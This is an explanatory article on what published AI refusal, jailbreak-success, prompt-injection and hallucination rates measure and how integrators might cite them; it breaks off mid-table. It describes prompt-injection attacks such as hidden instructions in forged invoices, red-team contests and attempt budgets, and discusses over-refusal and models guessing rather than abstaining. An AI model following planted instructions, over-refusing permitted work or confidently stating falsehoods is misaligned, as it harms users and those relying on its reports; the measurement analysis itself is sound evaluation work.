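# What a published refusal, jailbreak-success or hallucination rate asserts, and when it can serve as a contractual commitment

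## What a behavioural rate is

A behavioural rate is the share of tested cases in which an AI model did a specified thing, such as declining a request, giving way to an attack or stating something false. Developers publish these rates in a system card (or model card), a document released with a new model that describes how they tested it and what they found. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% for robustness to indirect prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it instead of doing the user's task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.23%.

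Taken at face value, the figure means that about 21 of every 10,000 attack queries got through. A company thinking of building on Astra would also want to know how many attacks OpenAI ran, who or what wrote them, and how many tries the attacker got. It would want to know whether OpenAI tested the bare model or the model with its production filters, who decided that an attack had failed, and how much the result might change if OpenAI ran the whole test again. A buyer can't learn any of this from the number alone. The buyer also can't tell from it that the denominator is attacks, and that the rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model goes wrong when nobody is attacking it.

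Astra's card describes the metric only as a defender success rate averaged per query, where the defender is the model under attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the set-up in a passage that the company added on August 3. The attacker is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, and it controls a single message in each scenario. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defending model. Neither passage gives the number of queries, the grader for these attacks or a margin of error.

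Astra's card gives a second figure for the same weakness. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that 8.5% would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers would form quite different pictures of Astra depending on whether they saw only the 8.5% or only the 99.79%.

### Why companies pass the figures on

OpenAI is the provider here: it develops the model and sells access to it. An integrator builds a product on a provider's model and is responsible to its own customers for what the product does. For example, an integrator might sell accounting firms an assistant that opens incoming invoices, checks them and prepares the payments. The firms will ask how often a forged invoice with a hidden instruction could make the assistant pay the wrong account. The integrator did not train the model and may have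 nobody on staff who could attack it thousands of times. OpenAI has attacked the model and published a result of 99.79%. The integrator can easily copy that figure into a security questionnaire, and from there it can easily end up in the contract.

Figures also help to sell models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) says the lowest hallucination score "could prove a significant selling point" with governments and institutions. A percentage also looks firmer than a verbal description. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short launch summary for Astra, describes the same improvement only as "significantly more robust to prompt injections", which gives a customer nothing to check. The percentage is more useful, provided the customer can find out what it measures, but whether it binds OpenAI is a separate legal question.

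### Refusal, jailbreak success and hallucination

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is good on harmful requests but bad on acceptable ones, where refusing is called over-refusal. Neither rate is very informative without the other, since a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless.

In results from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refusals of malicious requests and over-refusals moved together. On cyber-related test cases in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks (work that serves defenders and attackers alike) and refused malicious requests least often.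 An integrator that quoted only the favourable half of either result would mislead its customers, even though the figure was accurate.

Some providers now count more than refusals. The main safety metric in Astra's card is the safe completion rate. A response passes if neither its content nor any action the model takes breaks OpenAI's policies, so a model can pass by refusing or by giving a harmless partial answer.

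Jailbreak figures come from tests with an adversary. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a grader judges achieved within a stated number of attempts. Providers often publish the complement, the share not achieved, so that higher is better. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompt injection results are calculated the same way and belong in this family, although the hidden instruction may come from a third party and not from the user. The choice between a rate and its complement can make one measurement look like two. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on indirect injection at 3.77%, which is the complement of the 96.23% in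 Astra's card.

A hallucination rate is the share of answers in which the model presents something false as fact. OpenAI measures it on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, with identifying details removed. It counts how often the new model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. The same conversations therefore yield two hallucination rates, and the first can be high while the second is low. Other testers publish a score on a scale instead of a share. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, which does not mean that 54% of its answers were correct or that 46% were false.

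### The full sentence

Every rate in these families is short for a longer sentence:

*Of N cases drawn from population D, run on system S under conditions C, grader J marked a share R as behaviour B.*

The table explains each letter and fills it in, as far as OpenAI's two cards allow, for the 99.79%.

| Letter | What it stands for | In the 99.79% |
|---|---|---|
| N | The number of cases. A case may be one query, a whole conversation, or one attack goal with several tries at it. | Single queries; OpenAI's text gives no count |
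| D | The test population: the kind of requests that the test prompts are meant to stand for. | Agent tasks with a malicious instruction from GPT-Red in third-party content |
| S | The system: the exact model version, with whatever safeguards surround it. | GPT-6 Astra; OpenAI's text leaves open whether production safeguards were on |
| C | The conditions: the model's settings and tools, and what the attacker may do. | The attacker controls one message |
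| J | The grader: the person, rule or model that decides whether a response shows the behaviour. | Not identified |
| R | The observed share, which is the published percentage. | 99.79% |
| B | The behaviour, as the test defines it. | The model does not carry out the planted task |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out nearly the same parts for attack success rates, with L for the system, φ for its configuration and J for the judge. They object that jailbreaking researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea such as "safety" to prompts, a judge and percentages, without defining what the percentages measure.

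Changing a single letter can change R substantially. OpenAI set GPT-Red and human attackers against the same older model, GPT-5.1, in the same prompt injection scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. An integrator could not tell from either figure how vulnerable GPT-5.1 was without knowing who the attacker was. S changes too, often without any decision by the integrator. By November 17, 2026, OpenAI had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version, and the 99.79% does not automatically apply to that version.

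### The observed rate and the target quantity

R describes the results of a test. If the grader marked k of the N cases as showing behaviour B, then R = k/N, and only a counting mistake could make that figure wrong. But the accounting firms care about OpenAI's test cases only as evidence of the probability that the system will show behaviour B on a fresh case. That probability is the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. We can't observe it directly, so we use R to estimate it.

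Chouldechova and colleagues write the target quantity as a probability α. In its simplest form, with one attempt per prompt and no rewording of the prompt, it comes to

α = Pr[ s(L(P)) = 1 ], with P drawn at random from the population D.

Here P is a prompt, L(P) is the system's response to it, and s is an "oracle", a criterion that always gives the right verdict on whether the response counts as the behaviour. The observed rate is

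R = (1/N) × the sum of J(L(P)) over the N test prompts,

where J gives 1 for a case it marks and 0 for any other. Put side by side, the formulas differ in two respects. A finite list of prompts has taken the place of the population, and a fallible grader has taken the place of the oracle.

R can differ from α through either substitution. With a limited number of prompts, R will vary by chance, and a confidence interval expresses how much. The prompts may also be unlike the requests they are meant to represent, and the grader may miss real cases or flag false ones. More testing with the same kind of prompts and the same grader reduces only the chance error, so a million badly chosen prompts would still give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues care more about systematic mismeasurement than about sampling noise.

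Even a perfect estimate of α is no help if the definition of B is poor. Their example is a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### Descriptive and inferential claims

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary clinical trial to explain what a rate can support. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one and follow them for three years. Of the patients on the new treatment, 65% survive, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. The statement that 0.65 is larger than 0.40 is a descriptive claim about the people in the trial, and it is true whatever happens to anyone else.

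A doctor who concludes that future patients will live longer on the new treatment is making an inferential claim. The doctor is using the two survival rates as estimates for a wider population, and needs at least a statistical test showing that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Calling the new treatment *superior* goes further and makes an evaluative claim, since side effects, cost and access may matter as well as survival. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, adding more patients would not have made the conclusion valid, because the two target quantities would not have been comparable.

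Buyers of AI models can easily make that last mistake. Gray Swan also runs a public tracker of model risks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the tracker puts the probability of compromising Google's Gemini 4 Argon by indirect prompt injection at 2.3% across 15 attacks. OpenAI's 99.79% for Astra implies a failure rate of 0.21% per query. Comparing these two figures directly ignores the difference in units and makes Astra look about eleven times safer. The nearest counterpart for Astra is Gray Swan's 8.5% over 15 attempts, which is worse than Argon's 2.3%. This comparison is still rough, because the two Gray Swan tests may not use the same attacks.

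In the invoice example, the integrator can safely repeat the descriptive claim "In OpenAI's test, Astra withstood GPT-Red's injections in 99.79% of queries." "Our assistant will withstand 99.79% of hidden instructions" is inferential. It holds only if forged invoices resemble OpenAI's scenarios, the forgers attack about as well as GPT-Red does, and the assistant behaves like the system OpenAI tested. The published figure could be too low for the integrator's assistant, because most forgers are probably less skilled than GPT-Red, or too high, because a patient forger can send the same firm a new invoice every week.

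OpenAI warns against treating the error rates on several of its tests as estimates of error rates in real use. It built its main safety benchmark from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It also expects error rates on its hallucination test to be far higher than those in real use.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI did make an inferential claim, and it supported the claim with a simulation. Before release, it took a uniform random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, excluding conversations with images or other media and those of users who had not allowed this use of their data. Sol rewrote the final reply in each conversation, and an automatic grader labelled the results. From these labels, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 production turns with Sol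 would be graded as violating its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates with that model's actual rates. They typically differed by a factor of about 1.2, with larger gaps for rarer behaviours.

This forecast is much closer to what a customer wants to know than a score on deliberately hard prompts, but it covers only what OpenAI's grader would mark in ChatGPT conversations. The integrator with the invoice assistant has a different population of conversations and would have to run its own simulation.

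## Find out what was counted as a refusal or a hallucination

Providers do not share one definition of a refusal or a hallucination. Two companies may use the same word for different behaviours, or calculate the rate of the same behaviour from different totals. A buyer should therefore first find out which behaviour, B, was counted and what the N cases were.

### Refusals, partial answers and warnings

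Suppose someone at an accounting firm asks the invoice assistant to forge an invoice from a real supplier. The assistant might decline, or it might decline and suggest asking the supplier for a duplicate. It might give a partial answer, explaining which details auditors check on a suspicious invoice without producing a forgery. Or it might warn about fraud and then write the forgery anyway.

A tester who counts refusals in the ordinary sense would count a response that declines, with or without the suggestion, but probably not the partial answer, even though it does no harm. If the assistant wrote the forgery below a warning, a careless grader might see the warning and record a refusal.

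Counting unsafe outputs avoids these problems. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results for the company's models, describes two checks that an automatic grader ran. A response passed not_unsafe if it contained nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policies, and not_overrefuse if the model complied with a benign request. The partial answer about auditors would pass not_unsafe, and the forgery would fail it regardless of any warning that came first.

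The safe completion rate OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Astra also covers the model's actions, which matters for a product that can move money. If the assistant pays a fraudster and then writes that it can't help with fraud, a grader who reads only the text will record a refusal, but the case counts as a failure under the safe completion rate.

Anthropic's system cards report a harmless response rate for requests that break its policies and an over-refusal rate for benign ones. "Harmless" describes the output, so a harmless partial answer should pass. Lower is better for the over-refusal rate, unlike OpenAI's not_overrefuse. With identical prompts and graders, 2% on Anthropic's measure would be the same result as 98% on OpenAI's.

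Partial answers are harder to score when the request is benign. Suppose the firm asks what forged invoices usually look like, so that its staff can spot them, and the assistant offers two general tips and recommends a fraud specialist. If the check has only two outcomes, the grader must call this either compliance or refusal. Warnings can count too. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" to its answers, so it evidently tests for them.

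The table classifies each kind of response by the wording of these definitions. A provider may have instructed its grader to treat the doubtful cases differently, so a buyer should ask for the grader's instructions.

| Response | Harmful request, counting refusals | Harmful request, under not_unsafe, safe completion or harmless response | Benign request, under not_overrefuse or over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
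| Plain refusal | Refusal | Pass | Fail |
| Refusal that redirects the user to other help | Refusal | Pass | Fail, unless the grader accepts the redirection as help |
| Harmless partial answer | Usually not a refusal | Pass | Depends on how much the grader requires |
| Full answer after a warning | Not a refusal, unless the grader stops at the warning | Fail | Pass, though a grader may mark down the warning |

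A rate depends on the unit counted as well as the definition. OpenAI's standard safety tests score the model's final response in a conversation. Its tests using simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm instead measure the share of all assistant messages that comply with policy. If a test has 50 conversations with 20 assistant messages each, and ten of those conversations each contain one bad message, the model scores 99% by message (990 of 1,000 are safe) but only 80% by conversation. A test of final responses would miss every bad message that came earlier.

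Definitions also change between system cards while the metric's name stays the same. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores in an older card with its latest ones. An integrator checking whether a new version refuses more sensibly than the last should compare the figures for both models in the newer card.

### When another model answers

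Some of Anthropic's products make refusals harder to count because a separate system can intervene before the model responds. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). A blocked request then goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

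Fable 5.2, which followed in November, works similarly. Its classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits, and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

A blocked request may or may not count as a refusal, and accounts of the launch describe it differently. Corsummit (2026) writes that Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 "rather than refusing outright". *Behold Mythos!*, a launch report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Fable 5 "doesn't respond" to prompts on subjects such as security and biology. Both are accurate, because Fable 5 doesn't respond but the user may still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

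An invented example shows how far the counts can diverge. The classifiers block 40 of 1,000 requests, and the older model answers 30 of those and declines 10. Fable receives the other 960 and declines 15.

- Fable's own refusal rate is 15 out of 960, or 1.6%.
- The share of requests for which the user gets no answer from either model is 25 out of 1,000, or 2.5%.
- The share that Fable does not answer, for whatever reason, is 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%.

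A provider could defend any of these as the refusal rate. An integrator would want the 2.5% figure so it can predict how often its customers will get no answer. It would also want the 4% block rate, since customers may notice when a weaker model has written the answer.

The figures reported in the press do not settle the question. Corsummit reports that Fable 5's classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure at least has a denominator, the number of sessions, but a session can contain many requests. If every session had 25 requests, and 4% of sessions had exactly one block while the rest had none, the classifiers would have blocked 0.16% of requests.

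Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat, coding and office products. This figure is relative, so the fall could be from 10% of requests to 4.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.045%. The improvement announced for Fable 5.1 was also relative. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

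Applying each reduction in turn to the 5% would give a meaningless result. The 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions with any activation, whereas the later figures count interventions or blocks. Axios also gives no overall reduction for Fable 5.1.

Help Net Security puts the fall in blocks from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 at about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If these were the only categories, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. Accounting firms would seldom ask for exploits or biology research, so the integrator would learn little about its own customers even from an absolute block rate on this test.

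A drop in blocks can also be good or bad. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. If so, most of the drop should come from acceptable requests that the older classifiers blocked by mistake. But blocks would also drop if the new classifiers missed more misuse. To tell which happened, a buyer needs to know how many blocked requests were acceptable and how many harmful requests got through. Mistaken blocks have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

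### Wrong claims and wrong responses

Hallucination rates vary even more in what they count. The denominator may be all the claims in the model's answers, all the answers, all the questions asked, or only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A definition may not specify which, as when OpenAI's 2025 hub describes the hallucination rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated".

The step from claims to responses changes the figure most. Let p be the probability that a single claim is wrong, and let a response contain n claims. If errors occur independently of one another, the probability that the response contains at least one error is

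1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of claims are wrong, errors are independent, and each response contains 20 claims, about 18% of responses (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one wrong claim. The same model could therefore have a hallucination rate of 1% or 18%, depending on whether the rate is per claim or per response.

Suppose the invoice assistant copies 20 fields from each invoice, such as the supplier's name, the amounts and the account number. A field error rate of 1% would leave about 18 invoices in every 100 with at least one error. To reduce that to 5 in 100, the assistant would need a field error rate of about 0.26%.

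Independence is a strong assumption because errors tend to cluster, for example when a blurred scan makes a whole invoice hard to read. The share of responses containing an error is only 1% if every response is either entirely wrong or entirely right, and 20% if no response contains more than one error. A buyer who knows only the rate per claim can therefore tell only that the rate per response is between 1% and 20%. The provider can count the rate per response directly and should publish it.

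Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. At the same 1% error rate per claim, again assuming independence, about 5% of five-claim answers and 39% of 50-claim answers contain one. A provider could therefore improve its rate per response just by training the model to write less. This might benefit users, but it would not make individual claims more reliable.

OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations gives a rate per response, while Google's comparison counts individual claims. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Gemini 4 Carbon "cuts unsupported claims in its responses twice as much" as Gemini 4 Argon. Without a starting rate or a typical number of claims per response, readers can't convert this into a share of responses with an error.

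### Recalling facts and reading documents

When the assistant reads the total off an invoice, the correct answer is on the page, but when a bookkeeper asks which tax rate applies to a type of purchase, it may have to answer from what it learned in training. Both kinds of error are called hallucinations, although you learn little about one by testing for the other.

Tests of recall ask factual questions without supplying a source. The 2025 hub used SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 short-answer questions, and PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people. The models could not browse the web, and OpenAI expected browsing to improve some of the results.

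Faithfulness tests give the model a text and check whether its output agrees with that text. The software company Vectara runs a well-known one in which models summarise documents. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* describes a version with about 831 news documents, on which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% and an answer rate of 100%. The answer rate shows that the model did not get its low score by declining to summarise difficult documents.

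An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. If a forger has put the wrong account number on an invoice and the assistant copies it, the answer is faithful. The assistant might even be marked down for giving the supplier's real number from memory instead.

Mixing the two kinds of test leads to misleading comparisons. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) cites Vectara's rates of 7% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries, which he calls the easy cases. The article then gives 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon on difficult factual questions. These figures don't show that Carbon recalls obscure facts more reliably than GPT 5.4 summarises a page in front of it, because the 4.2% is not a share of all Carbon's answers.

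### What the 4.2% is a percentage of

Carbon's figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Declan Jackson and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to measure whether models recall facts accurately and abstain when they can't. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Artificial Analysis asks each model every question once, without tools.

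Voss writes that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the test, defines the rate differently:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate describes what the model does when it fails to produce the correct answer.

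In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the model answers 550 correctly and 19 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 431.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly (Artificial Analysis's definition) | 19 / 450 | 4.2% |
| Questions the model attempted | 19 / 569 | 3.3% |
| All questions | 19 / 1,000 | 1.9% |

All three rates come from the same 19 errors. Artificial Analysis's definition gives the highest rate here, so a reader who took its 4.2% as a share of all questions would think the model makes more than twice as many errors as it does.

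The definition can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model gets 5 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 955. Its rate would be 40 out of 995, or 4.0%, which looks slightly better than 4.2%, even though 40 of its 45 attempted answers are wrong. A model with 800 right answers, 19 wrong ones and 181 abstentions would make no more errors than the model in the table and answer 250 more questions correctly, but its rate would be higher, at 19 out of 200, or 9.5%. Artificial Analysis's rate is a reasonable measure of whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, but a poor guide to how often a user will get a false answer.

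The 4.2% figure also may not belong to Carbon. In early November, Artificial Analysis listed Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, the lowest rate. Voss may have attributed Argon's figure to Carbon, or Artificial Analysis may have revised its results in the November 7 update that the article cites. An integrator quoting either number should take it from the results page and give the date of access.

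Other writers have misread the same test. Tom's Hardware described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate because it had the top score, 54, but that was its net score, which rewards correct answers as well as penalising wrong ones. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

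A longer system card doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Google's safety report for Argon is 217 pages long, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

### Abstaining and guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain. Guessing raises its accuracy when the guess is right and its hallucination rate when the guess is wrong. The usual way of marking tests favours guessing.

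Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining on any test that awards one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Abstaining always scores zero. If a finite list of plausible answers must include an acceptable one, at least one answer on the list has some chance of earning the point, even when it is uncertain which answer the grader will accept. Giving that answer therefore has an expected score above zero, however unlikely it is to be right.

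Many of the field's best-known tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. It adds that training on human preferences can also discourage models from expressing uncertainty, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, which is positive only if

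p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains (c = 1), the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. An accounting firm that considers a wrong tax rate nine times as bad as a right one is good would want the assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

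AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to c = 1. Artificial Analysis says a score of zero means equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which suggests that the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The older Gemini 3 figures fit this formula, since 54 minus about 40 is close to the reported score of 13. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on a difficult question.

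Artificial Analysis's headline results don't include an abstention rate, but the same formula can be used to estimate how often today's leading models abstain. Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is the share of questions it answered correctly, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 59%. Carbon answered about 5% of the questions wrong and gave no answer or only a partial one to more than a third. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%.

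Fable 5.1 gave somewhat more right answers than Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones, so a firm would choose Fable 5.1 on accuracy alone and Carbon, by a wide margin, on hallucination rate alone. Which is better depends on what the firm does with unanswered questions. If staff can look up an answer in a minute, it matters little that Carbon leaves more questions unanswered.

OpenAI and Anthropic found the same difference when each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's public models in the summer of 2025, an exercise OpenAI (2025) describes in a report published on August 27. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, the Claude models refused often in OpenAI's hallucination tests and so were less likely to offer an answer when they might be wrong. Fable 5.1's results suggest that a buyer shouldn't assume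 Anthropic's models will always be this cautious, but the tests were different, so comparing the two results doesn't measure a change.

Developers can train a model to abstain more or less often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and reinforces the better ones. Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and error. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A model can therefore abstain more without losing one right answer for every wrong one it avoids, but the provider still chooses how much to encourage abstention and may choose differently for a later version.

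*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a method for making existing models abstain when they lack evidence. The paper counted correct abstentions as accurate, and any answer given where the model should have abstained as a hallucination. On 50 questions, the method brought accuracy to 96–98% and hallucination to 0–4% across three OpenAI models, but it made two of them each abstain on 10% of the questions they could have answered. In a further test of 100 questions supplied without evidence, even a true answer counted as a hallucination. A provider that adopted this definition would publish a rate that is not comparable with AA-Omniscience or OpenAI's figures.

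A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining on answerable questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. A hallucination rate therefore needs to be reported with an abstention rate measured on the same questions, just as a refusal rate needs to be reported with an over-refusal rate from the same version of the model with the same safeguards.

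A hallucination result is most useful as four counts: right, wrong, partial and not attempted. The integrator can calculate every rate in the table above from these counts, whichever denominator the provider chose. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the integrator could tell the accounting firms to expect 19 false answers and to have somebody available for the 431 questions the assistant would leave unanswered.

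## Find out how many attempts a jailbreak rate allows

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so an attack success rate depends on how many tries the tester allowed. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes an earlier contest at Gray Swan, the company whose test of GPT-6 Astra appears in OpenAI's card. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. They caused policy violations in about 4% of chats but broke 100% of the agents.

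Chouldechova and colleagues call "attack success rate" misleading because jailbreaking studies usually count goals rather than attacks. In the invoice example, one goal might be to make the assistant pay a forger's account. If the tester allows 15 forged invoices and the fourth one works, the goal counts as achieved, and the three failures don't appear in the rate. The number of tries per goal is the attempt budget. For the same model and attacker, a bigger budget can raise the rate but can't lower it.

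Some testers publish the share of attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Astra's result on Gray Swan's later benchmark is also 8.5%, but that figure allows 15 attempts per scenario. At 8.5% per attempt, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 74% of the time if every scenario were equally hard.

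A jailbreak rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in that competition could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They count every chat as an attempt, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Counting only submissions would give 12.8%.

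### How success builds up over repeated attempts

The formula for wrong claims in a response also works for repeated attacks. If p is now the probability that one attempt achieves a particular goal, and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts achieves it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A test normally has many goals, some easier than others. If goal i has probability pᵢ and there are m goals, the expected attack success rate with a budget of k is the average

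A(k) = (1/m) × the sum of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] over the m goals.

Putting the published one-attempt rate into the first formula as p, instead of averaging the formula's results across goals, gives too high a figure unless all goals are equally hard. An attacker can achieve each goal only once, so repeated successes on an easy goal raise the share of successful attempts without adding to the number of goals achieved. The function 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is concave in p when k is above 1, and the average of a concave function is never higher than the function of the average (Jensen's inequality).

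Suppose a tester tries ten kinds of forged invoice on the assistant. Nine never work and the tenth works 20% of the time, so the average success rate is 2% per attempt. If every kind worked 2% of the time, a tester who tried each one 15 times would be expected to succeed at least once with 26% of them. Here the expected share is 9.6%, and more attempts can't raise it above 10%, because only one of the ten kinds ever works.

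Anthropic publishes enough about Claude Opus 5 to show this effect in a real test. On a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Equally hard goals would have given

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even a one-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap is larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had rates of 3.1% and 20.0% on the same attacks. If all the goals had been equally hard, the second rate would have been about 38%.

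The gap could be explained by differences between goals, or by attempts not being independent. If a forger sends 15 nearly identical invoices, whatever stopped the first will probably stop the rest, so the forger has far fewer than 15 separate chances. A forger who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

### One model, several budgets

For three other tests of Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table gives the results with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting) and without added safeguards. The last column applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

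| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected if all scenarios were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

Browser use looks almost seven times as risky as coding when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, but coding looks nearly four times as risky as browser use when measured by the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt. The attacker had 20 times as many attempts in coding. Coding and computer use, where the model operates a screen with mouse and keyboard, have almost the same success rate per attempt but very different rates per scenario. All of the roughly 15 successful attempts in computer use hit the same scenario.

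The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. A provider could truthfully report this result as either an improvement or a decline.

Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied even more by setting. Superalign, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's system card, reports no successful injections in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. When Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, Anthropic's figures for injection success were 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

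| Opus 4.6 setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
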